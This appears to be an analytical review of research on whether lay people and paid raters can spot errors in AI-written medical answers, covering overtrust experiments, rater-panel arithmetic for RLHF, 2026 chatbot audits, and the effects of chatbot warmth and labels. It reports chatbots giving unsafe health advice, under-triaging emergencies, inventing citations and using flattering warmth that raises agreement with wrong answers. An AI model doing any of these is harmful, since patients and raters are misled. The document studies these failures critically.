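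Something more general than subject knowledge also seems to affect whether people believe false health claims. Alabri cites research by Scherer and colleagues in which people who believed misinformation on one health topic tended to believe it on others. Attitudes could explain this as easily as skill, since people who favoured alternative medicine were among the more susceptible.

### Whether people know what they don't know

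A rater who lacks the relevant knowledge does less harm if they realise it and say so. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the popular idea that the least competent people overrate themselves the most because they lack the skill to recognise their own mistakes.

Lyons and colleagues looked for this effect in a national survey of Americans. The 593 participants each judged 18 headlines about cancer, 12 accurate and 6 inaccurate, and then guessed how well they had done compared with other Americans. The quarter who were worst at telling the accurate headlines from the inaccurate ones placed themselves at the 60th percentile on average, meaning better than about 60% of people, while the best quarter placed themselves at the 71st.

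But McIntosh and colleagues warn that subtracting real scores from self-ratings produces this pattern almost automatically. If people had no idea how they had done and all guessed the 60th percentile, the worst quarter, whose true average is about the 12.5th percentile, would overrate themselves by about 47.5 points, and the best quarter would underrate themselves. The table compares this hypothetical case with what Lyons and colleagues found.

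| Quarter, by actual discernment | Observed overrating, in percentile points | Overrating if everyone guessed the 60th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +47 | +47.5 |
| Second | +19 | +22.5 |
| Third | −2 | −2.5 |
| Highest | −17 | −27.5 |

The two columns are close except in the top quarter, where people had some sense of having done well. So the worst performers placed themselves far too high, but they seem to have been no less aware of how well they had done than people in the middle. People were not overconfident on every measure. When Lyons and colleagues asked people how many of the 18 headlines they had judged correctly, the median person guessed one fewer than the true number.

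Overconfidence also did little to explain behaviour. Participants had let the survey company track their web browsing for about four weeks. Those who overrated their ability to judge claims, relative to other people, were more likely to visit low-credibility health sites and believed more myths about what causes cancer. Once the researchers separated self-rating from actual discernment, poor discernment accounted for both links. They conclude that teaching people to judge claims better would probably do more good than warning them that they are overconfident.

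McIntosh and colleagues avoided the subtraction by asking people how confident they were after each of the 30 statements, on a four-point scale. Less knowledgeable people were less confident, with fitted average confidence rising from 2.0 for the lowest score to 2.7 for the highest. COVID-sceptical people were slightly less confident than others. In *Perceptions of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, which asked about difficulty in general terms, two-thirds of social media users said they found it hard to tell true health information from false. Those who found it hard were more likely to use social media information in their health decisions, so people who know their limits are not necessarily more cautious.

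The more serious problem for a developer is that the least knowledgeable people in the British results couldn't tell which of their answers were mistakes. They sensed that they knew little, but they were about equally unsure whether their answers were right or wrong. Knowledgeable people were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

Suppose a rater judges 100 answers and gets 40 wrong, and the developer sends a doctor the 30 judgements the rater is least sure of. If the rater's confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, those 30 will contain about 12 of the mistakes, as would 30 picked at random. The remaining mistakes, roughly 28, will go into the training data.

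## Inaccurate AI medical answers rated as highly as doctors' answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran a set of experiments to measure how often lay people miss mistakes in AI medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, they asked about 300 members of the public to judge short answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model.

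The researchers took 150 anonymous questions and the doctors' answers to them from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply to patients. One patient asked how to tape his fingers for American football, and another asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, also answered each question.

Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, judged whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate. A "yes" counted 3 points, a "maybe" 2 and a "no" 1. The 56% of AI answers that scored at least 10 of the possible 12 points were classed as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low accuracy.

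"Inaccurate" is often too strong a word for these answers. The physicians' instructions defined "maybe" as information that was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation. Three maybes and a yes add up to 9, so an answer could fall into the low group even if no physician had found a false statement in it.

The researchers used this material to make a pool of 90 answers: 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate ones from GPT-3, and 30 from doctors. Each participant read 10 of them, chosen at random.

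### What readers accepted

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, about what random guessing would give. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Failing to recognise AI-written answers is harmless if readers can still spot bad advice. In the second experiment, 96 other people rated the answers without knowing their source.

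| Average rating | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would need to search for more (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

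People rated accurate AI answers significantly higher than doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. They also rated inaccurate AI answers slightly higher than doctors' answers, but those differences were not statistically significant. None of the differences in what people said they would do next were significant either.

The journal abstract, on MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, emphasizes the comparison with doctors. This is a poor test of whether readers notice errors, because a doctor's answer can be correct and still make a bad impression. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors usually volunteer their answers on online health forums and were probably trying to be useful rather than as thorough as possible.

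Developers need to know whether readers can tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. Shekar and colleagues tested this and reported the results in the statistical tables at the end of the preprint. The differences were not statistically significant for validity (p = 0.12), trust (p = 0.16) or completeness (p = 0.18).

Readers may still have been slightly more likely to accept accurate answers. They accepted 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones, a discernment of 8 percentage points. The p-value of 0.12 includes a correction for making three comparisons. Without it, the p-value would be about 0.06, and the plausible range for discernment would be roughly 0 to 16 points. Even 16 would be low compared with the 60 or so points that people with inadequate health literacy reached on short health statements in Lowry and colleagues' experiments. However, those statements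 were plainly true or unsupported, and many of GPT-3's were neither.

The third experiment gives some evidence that the 8-point gap is real. Another 100 people rated answers from the same pool after reading that a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI had written them. Averaged over the three labels, they judged about 95% of accurate AI answers valid, 88% of inaccurate ones and 83% of doctors' answers, almost the same as before. However, the researchers tested only the effect of the labels, not the gap between accurate and inaccurate answers. Because the answers were the same, the similar results also don't show that readers would do equally well on a new set.

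The labels made a significant difference only to trust. Doctors' answers scored 4.15 for trust when labelled as written by a doctor and 3.75 when labelled as written by a doctor assisted by AI. Accurate AI answers scored 4.55 when labelled as written by a doctor and 4.10 when labelled as written by an AI. For inaccurate AI answers, the labels made no significant difference (4.09 for "doctor" and 3.93 for "AI"). The researchers did not test whether the label's effect differed between accurate and inaccurate AI answers. If it did, readers may have sensed that something was wrong with the inaccurate ones.

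A few features of the design limit how far these figures apply to paid raters. GPT-3 wrote only one answer per question, so the accurate and inaccurate answers were about different questions, and participants may approve more readily of answers to some questions than to others. Participants might also have said yes to "Is this a valid response?" because the answer addressed the question properly, without meaning that it was true. Finally, they only imagined being the patient, and someone with the illness might know more about it, or might be more anxious and easier to persuade. Paid raters are in much the same position as the participants, so the role-play is less of a problem for predicting their ratings than for predicting what patients would do.

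### Easier to understand at the same readability score

Readers said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' answers. In the second experiment, their average rating for understanding was 4.58 out of 5 for accurate AI answers, 4.48 for inaccurate ones and 3.97 for doctors' answers. Doctors' answers also scored lower than AI answers in the first experiment, but the gap was smaller.

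Length and readability scores do not explain this. Doctors' answers averaged 47 words, accurate AI answers 44 and inaccurate ones 40. Their average Reading Ease scores were 25, 21 and 30, all difficult by Flesch's standard. None of these differences was significant. The published p-values are consistent with a comparison of all 300 answers, not just the 90 that participants read, so the differences among those 90 could have been somewhat larger.

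The AI answers were probably more fluent than the doctors' answers, even though their readability scores were similar, because the doctors' answers had faults that a readability formula does not measure. The doctor who explained finger taping wrote "iif you single tape a figure 8" and misspelled "circulation". Another began by copying out the patient's question. GPT-3's answer on taping opened with "There are a few ways that you can tape your hands and fingers" and went on in complete, correctly spelled sentences. Shekar and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that they had ruled out differences in language as an explanation for the ratings.

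Being easy to understand may have helped the AI answers win trust, though the experiment can't separate this from other differences, such as how directly an answer addressed the question. It didn't help readers find the errors, because they felt they understood accurate and inaccurate AI answers about equally well. The small differences between the two were not significant in either experiment.

The question about lung surgery shows why errors were hard for readers to spot. GPT-3 replied that lung reduction surgery might improve the trapped air but was not guaranteed to. The doctor said it would not, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube, while lung reduction is an elective operation for something else. GPT-3's answer sounds modest and reasonable, and only someone who knows where the air comes from could object to it.

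### Physicians who knew which answers came from AI

The four physicians who graded GPT-3's answers knew that an AI had written them. To test whether this affected the grades, Shekar and colleagues had three of them also grade the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians graded both sets of answers without being told the source. Three physicians graded each answer in each condition, so combined scores could range from 3 to 9.

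| Average score | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, source hidden | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| Accuracy, source known | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Completeness, source hidden | 7.43 | 7.23 |
| Completeness, source known | 7.29 | 6.29 |

Physicians who didn't know the source of the answers rated AI and doctors' answers about the same. A different group, who knew the source, rated the AI answers more than a point lower for accuracy but gave the doctors' answers nearly the same scores as the first group had. If the second group had simply been stricter, it would have rated the doctors' answers lower too.

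This weakens the study's main finding, because the answers were divided into accurate and inaccurate using grades from physicians who knew the source. The blind scores for AI answers averaged 8.11, with a standard deviation of 0.96. This means that at most about 17% of the answers can have scored 6 or less, the cut-off for low accuracy with three physicians, whatever the exact distribution. In the grades used for the experiments, 44% were in the low group. The rule for four physicians was slightly stricter, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but the difference is large.

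Shekar and colleagues read the lower scores as bias against AI. If that is right, many of the "inaccurate" answers were acceptable, and readers who accepted them made no mistake. But the physicians who knew that AI had written the answers may have read more carefully and found faults that the blind group missed. The scores fit either explanation. An independent check of each answer against medical guidelines would show which is right.

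### What one rater's approval is worth

Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the grades are right and that 0.95 and 0.87 are the rates at which a typical rater accepts accurate and inaccurate answers. Of 1,000 answers like GPT-3's, 560 are accurate and 440 inaccurate. The rater approves 532 of the accurate ones and 383 of the inaccurate ones, so the share of approved answers that are inaccurate is:

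383 ÷ (383 + 532) = 42%

Before rating, 44% of the answers were inaccurate. The rater's rejections are more informative, since 57 of the 85 rejected answers, or about two in three, were inaccurate. But the rater rejected too few answers to change the share of inaccurate ones much among those that remain.

Comparing two answers, the usual task in RLHF, does not solve this problem. Suppose a rater sees one accurate and one inaccurate answer, picks whichever looks valid, and chooses at random when both do or neither does. The choice would be random in 83% of pairs, and the rater would pick the accurate answer in 54% of all pairs. Real raters would probably break ties by style or length instead, so a surface feature could decide most of their choices.

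The obvious remedy is to ask more people. With five independent raters and a majority vote, the chance that an answer passes is:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

where p is the chance that one rater accepts it. For inaccurate answers p is 0.87, and the formula gives 98%. So the majority approves more of the inaccurate answers than a single rater does, and the approved set is about 44% inaccurate, as if nobody had looked.

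A majority vote improves accuracy only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. Raters who accept 87% of inaccurate answers are usually wrong about them. If one rater in five notices an error, the other four outvote that rater.

Requiring all five raters to approve an answer works better. About half of the inaccurate answers (0.87⁵ = 0.50) and 77% of the accurate ones pass, so 34% of the approved answers are inaccurate. The developer pays for five ratings per answer and discards 127 of the 560 accurate answers.

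A very large panel could do better still, because eight points of discernment, a weak signal from one rater, becomes a strong signal when enough independent ratings are combined. With 100 independent raters, accurate answers would get about 95 approvals on average and inaccurate ones about 87. If the developer kept only answers with at least 92 approvals, 94% of the accurate answers and 8% of the inaccurate ones would pass.

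### Raters with the same blind spots

That last result depends entirely on the raters being independent, meaning here that each new reader has the same 13% chance of catching any inaccurate answer. But some errors are harder to catch than others. Lay readers can catch a contradiction but seldom a plausible wrong dose, and adding more lay readers doesn't add the knowledge needed to recognize that the dose is wrong.

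Suppose that 80% of the inaccurate answers contain an error that no lay rater can see, so every rater accepts them, while raters accept the other 20% only 35% of the time. The average acceptance rate is still 87%, so a single rater performs the same as before. The table compares this case with independent raters. In both cases, 44% of the answers are inaccurate to begin with, and raters make independent mistakes about the accurate ones.

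| Rule for approval | Accurate answers approved | Inaccurate answers approved: independent | Inaccurate answers approved: shared blind spots | Share of approved answers inaccurate: independent | Share of approved answers inaccurate: shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 95% | 87% | 87% | 42% | 42% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 85% | 44% | 40% |
| All 5 | 77% | 50% | 80% | 34% | 45% |
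| At least 92 of 100 | 94% | 8% | 80% | 7% | 40% |

When raters share blind spots, requiring unanimous approval is slightly worse than no rating at all. It removes 23% of the accurate answers, because a single careless rejection discards an answer, but only 20% of the inaccurate ones. A majority vote now helps a little, since raters are usually right about the errors they can see. But no rule and no number of raters can remove the 352 answers whose errors are invisible to all of them. The inaccurate share therefore cannot fall below about 39% unless the developer discards answers with invisible errors more often than accurate ones, which these raters cannot do.

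The 80% figure is invented. Shekar and colleagues collected 8 to 12 ratings for each answer, so their raw data could show whether some inaccurate answers fooled every rater while others fooled only a few. A developer could run the same check on its own ratings if an expert had first marked which answers were wrong.

Raters can also make the same mistakes because they all respond to the same cue, and medical training does not prevent this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions both unaided and with advice from a language model that cited sources. Physicians who were right unaided resisted wrong advice 92% of the time if none of the cited sources seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time if at least one did. Supporting citations also made physicians who were wrong unaided more likely to take correct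 advice (77% against 34%).

The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, so some may have called it supportive because they were already persuaded. Even so, five raters who see the same convincing reference are likely to make the same mistake. The calculation that assumes independent raters would then overstate how many errors the panel would catch.

### How often chatbots were wrong in 2026 audits

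GPT-3 is long out of date, so we can't use the 44% figure to estimate how often current chatbots go wrong. Several audits appeared in 2026, but some tested models that were already old.

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. According to HealthDay (2026), two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

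The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* notes that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers.

Chatbots did better on people's own questions, even when the models were older. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), 34 people at Penn State University submitted 212 real or imagined health concerns with a chatbot's answers, and nine physicians judged about 76% of the answers accurate. The university publicised the study in 2026, but the models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B, none newer than 2024, according to Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*. The answers were also entries in a competition that gave most of its prizes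 for accurate answers but one for the answer most likely to cause harm, so they are not quite a sample of everyday use.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent and most careful test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026, they put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots. A third of the questions described emergencies, a third described problems that needed a doctor within about three days, and a third were routine. Before the chatbots were given the questions, an expert panel wrote down what a good answer to each had to contain. Two respiratory physicians then graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

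| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Advised too little urgency, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Advised too little urgency, emergencies only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

Xiao and colleagues designed the questions as a stress test, with far more emergencies than patients would normally ask about, so everyday error rates are probably lower. But lay readers would struggle to spot the errors that remain. An answer can describe asthma correctly and still tell someone to wait until tomorrow when they should call an ambulance. Only the level of urgency is wrong, and judging that takes clinical knowledge.

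Easier questions produce much higher scores. In *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, five chatbots answered 33 questions that parents ask about anaesthesia for children. Between 91% and 100% of each chatbot's answers were accurate, and none gave more than one unsafe answer. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* tested GPT-5.5 and four other models on 20 questions each and found no harmful advice and nothing that contradicted guidelines. The weaker models' faults were mostly omissions, which lay readers would also struggle to notice because they would have to know what was missing.

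AI models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, which compared three models from around the end of 2025, found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Supporting citations strongly swayed physicians, so invented ones could seriously mislead raters who don't check them.

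Real sources can also mislead. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which private clinics promote stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers. A rater who follows such a link finds a real page that agrees with the answer.

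The share of bad answers in these audits ranged from zero to about half, depending on the model, the questions and what the graders counted as a fault. On ordinary questions, good recent models seem to be wrong far less often than GPT-3 was. The physicians who graded the answers presumably knew they came from AI, so some may have marked them too harshly, as the physicians who saw labels in Shekar and colleagues' study may have done.

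As models improve, raters' rejections become much less reliable. On the respiratory questions, 12% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers were unacceptable. If raters still accept 95% of good answers and 87% of bad ones, about 11% of the answers they approve are bad, so keeping only approved answers again barely lowers the share of bad ones. Only about a quarter of the answers they reject are bad, compared with two-thirds for GPT-3, because there are so many more good answers to reject by mistake. A developer who trained a model to avoid the answers these raters reject would mostly be training it away from good answers.

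The old acceptance rates may not hold for new models. But raters seem unlikely to catch a larger share of the errors than they did with GPT-3, since the errors that remain in a better model tend to be subtle.

### Patients and physicians on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at its original size with current models, but a small study comes close. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, each answered by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians rated the three models differently, while the lay people rated all three favourably.

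This result could mean that lay readers missed the differences physicians saw, but it may also reflect the different questions the two groups answered. Physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and possible harm, while lay people rated ease of understanding, trustworthiness and how easy the advice was to act on. Three models could differ in accuracy and be equally easy to understand, in which case both groups would be right. Trustworthiness is the only lay rating that should have followed the physicians' scores, and ten people is a small sample for measuring it.

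Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, compared patients' and physicians' views on advice about type 2 diabetes. They interviewed 21 patients in northern China who had used AI for their diabetes. The patients recalled 784 questions they had asked it. Seven diabetes specialists then scored four AI systems' answers to a selection of such questions for accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and practical usefulness.

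The patients were satisfied with AI overall (8.1 out of 10) and found it very convenient (9.1), but gave it only 5.6 for fitting advice to their own case and 5.1 for psychological support. The specialists thought the systems explained facts and gave lifestyle advice well, but did worst on medication and emotional support. Chen and colleagues call polished wording a "fluency illusion" when it gives an answer more authority than its medical content deserves.

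Patients and specialists agreed that AI cannot take over a doctor's role, responds poorly to distress, and gives advice that is too general. A patient can notice all three weaknesses without knowing any pharmacology. The patients never rated the answers that the specialists scored, so the study does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong statement about a drug. Their questions about medication suggest that many would not, since they asked about doses and effects without being aware that other illnesses or drugs could change the answer.

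Several of these patients used AI to prepare for an appointment, so their doctors had a chance to correct a bad answer. One said they would always trust the doctor over the AI if the two disagreed. Raters lack this safeguard because their approval goes straight into the data, with no later appointment where a doctor could correct the answer.

Many users have no such appointment either. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, report that about a third of American adults had used AI for health information or advice by March 2026. They argue that users don't report errors they would otherwise complain about, because fluent, confident prose gives them no sign that anything is wrong. Someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation.

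A case report describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them, and they could not retrieve the conversation to see what it had told him.

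## Chatbot tone and the decision to check an answer

The AI answers in Shekar and colleagues' experiments were single blocks of text. A current chatbot holds a conversation, and may greet the user, refer to something they said earlier and finish by offering more help. This friendly manner is a surface feature, because a chatbot can be just as friendly when it is wrong. Friendliness might make readers believe more of what the chatbot tells them, and might also make them less likely to check it.

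### A chatty health assistant that gave false advice

For *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 American adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant, Aida, actually followed a script containing false claims. McVerry (2026) reports one of these claims, that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Sundar's university, Penn State.

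Some participants met a chatty Aida. A Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), describes what that involved. Aida greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. The other participants got a version without these touches. Liao and Sundar also divided people by how they could check the claims:

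- One group had no way to check.
- One group saw only a signal. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, while Век describes a "check this information" button that did not work.
- One group had to click a button and see the check before going on.
- One group could click the button or skip it.

People trusted the chatty Aida more, even though its claims were false. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A chatty manner makes that assumption less likely to come to mind, so people have one less reason to distrust the chatbot. The chatty manner did not make Aida seem more accurate or objective.

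The random assignment supports the effect on trust better than the explanation for it, because the researchers could not assign people to hold a stereotype. The explanation also seems less settled because Liao and Sundar credited a different shortcut, "social presence" (roughly, the sense of dealing with another person), in an earlier conference abstract about an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The two explanations may be compatible, since something that feels like a person feels less like a machine.

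Checking reduced belief in the claims, while the signal alone made almost no difference. Век reports that 61 of the 122 people who could choose whether to click did so, and McVerry puts the figure at "nearly half". Those 61 may have been more doubtful to begin with. The group that had to click provides better evidence because people were assigned to it at random.

However, this checking tool was unusually good. It took one click, and the assistant was wrong every time. Because participants saw no true claims, the experiment also can't show whether checking helped them tell true claims from false ones.

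### Warmth with right and wrong answers

For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recruited 199 participants online, and each answered six multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. For every participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong.

Yazan and colleagues chose plausible wrong answers that were common in search results. For example, when asked which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror, the chatbot might answer Asian elephants instead of the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins.

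Half of the experiment's material came from a neutral chatbot and half from a warm one, and each participant saw only one of them. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral one's answers without changing the content. It opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

The table shows how the chatbot's warmth and three of the participants' attitudes were related to agreement with it. Each figure is the number by which the odds of agreeing (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing) are multiplied. For the attitudes, the figures compare people one standard deviation apart.

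| | Odds of agreeing with right answers | Odds of agreeing with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | × 1.9 | × 2.1 |
| More trust in chatbots generally | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| More familiarity with the topic | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| Stronger belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 0.21 | × 0.15 |

Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 66% chance of agreeing with the warm one when it was right, and about 67% when it was wrong.

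Warmth had nearly the same effect on people's responses to right and wrong answers, and the difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because it was statistically significant (p = 0.030), while the effect on right answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth seems to have made people more lenient towards the chatbot without making them worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It had no significant effect on how many questions they answered correctly.

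Trust in chatbots likewise helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Over all six questions, these effects roughly cancelled out because the chatbot was wrong half the time. If it were right nine times in ten, more trusting people would score higher than less trusting people, but would still miss more of its errors.

The experiment may understate the effect of tone, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. Participants also seldom seemed aware of tone's influence. When Yazan and colleagues asked them how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven of the 199 mentioned its warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. A developer who asks raters whether tone affected their ratings would probably learn little.

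### Advice from a nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT

A label can change how people respond to the same words. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, readers trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested labels on 1,502 American adults, who read conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice. Each group saw the adviser labelled as a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

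The patient wanted to lower their cholesterol in one conversation and had chest discomfort in another. The researchers also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For cholesterol, the intuitive advice was to cut down on saturated fat, and the counterintuitive advice was to eat full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to go straight to the emergency department, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Landrum and colleagues describe the counterintuitive advice as accurate too.

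| | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Patient should follow it (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

People found advice more credible when it was labeled as coming from a human nurse, but labeling the AI a medical specialist made its advice no more credible than labeling it ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message's content mattered more than its source. That is true of people's judgments about whether the patient should follow the advice, where intuitiveness made nearly twice as much difference as the nurse label. Intuitiveness and the nurse label affected credibility about equally.

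Readers rated good advice lower because it surprised them, so comparing it with what they already believed misled them. The same habit would presumably lead them to favour a false claim that sounds like common sense, though Landrum and colleagues did not test false advice.

The penalty for counterintuitive advice was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20). Some of this may be reasonable caution. If a chatbot tells someone with chest discomfort to take an antacid, wrongly believing it is much worse than making an unnecessary trip to hospital.

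The nurse's advantage was about the same for both kinds of advice, so labels seem to raise or lower acceptance by a similar amount whichever kind is given. Labels may have less effect outside the experiment, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not say who had given the advice. The labels also affected people differently, as those more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse, but not ChatGPT, as more competent. The correlation was only 0.18, so scepticism accounted for about 3% of the variation in the nurse's competence ratings.

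### Answers that express doubt

Chatbots could warn readers by marking uncertain answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions with help from an AI whose answers sometimes began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". They agreed with those answers less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they relied less on wrong answers.

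Yazan and colleagues, who built on that experiment, describe less encouraging results. Uncertainty did not prompt people to look for more information. People with access to the AI checked other sources less than people without it, and did worse on the questions. Searching the web helped those who had the AI, but they still did worse than those without it.

A chatbot's doubt about a false claim can even make readers believe it more. In *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023), a language model fact-checked political headlines for readers. A later version, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), reports that the headlines came from 40 real news stories, half of them true and half false. The model was reasonably good at debunking the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's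 ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

The two experiments' results may differ because of what people believed beforehand. Someone about to accept a medical answer has a reason to hesitate if the AI sounds unsure, but the same uncertainty may make a person who already suspects a headline is false think the headline could be true.

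People also move towards an AI's verdict when it gives no reasons. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues asked people to judge health statements, then told some of them only that "the AI thinks" a statement was true or false. More than half shifted their judgement towards the AI's. Getting any suggestion often mattered more than the kind of advice that came with it.

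Expressed doubt therefore helps only if the model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones, and if the doubt applies to the part that is wrong. GPT-3's answer about lung surgery, for instance, expressed doubt about whether the operation would succeed but not about whether it was the right operation.

### Who looks an answer up

Most studies of whether people check answers rely on what people say they do. Yazan and colleagues instead had participants install a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened. A button beside each question led to a Google search, and participants could also use any other source.

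They split into two camps. For all six questions, 82 of the 199 visited at least one ordinary website, meaning one that was not an AI tool. Another 63 visited none for any question, which leaves only 54 who checked some answers and not others. The researchers' statistical model separates differences between people from the randomness in each yes-or-no decision, and on its scale that randomness has a fixed variance of about 3.29:

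Share of the unexplained variation that lies between people = 28.50 ÷ (28.50 + 3.29) = 90%

Whether someone looked an answer up depended mostly on the person. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit an ordinary website. The chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked, though in this experiment it seems to have affected what they concluded.

Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to how often participants checked its answers either (p = 0.92). They checked more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they still checked right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

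If raters behaved like these participants and each answer went to one rater, about a third of the answers would go to someone who never opens an ordinary website. The true share could well be higher, because most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed knew that it was recording them. Most participants in Degachi and colleagues' smaller experiment opened no links.

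Self-reports also suggest that checking is uncommon. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports an online survey of 297 people. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information, only 12 had cross-checked it, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. But only 30 of the 63 had followed the chatbot's advice, which was also a lower rate than for the other sources. Some may have skipped checking because they never meant to act on the answer.

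Reminders to check have a mixed record. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) showed AI search answers about the 2024 European elections to 1,417 people in Germany and asked which they would verify. Disclaimers advising them to verify did not make them more likely to do so, which fits the failure of Liao and Sundar's signal. Credible-looking sources made them less likely to verify, so an invented reference to a respectable journal could discourage the check that would expose it.

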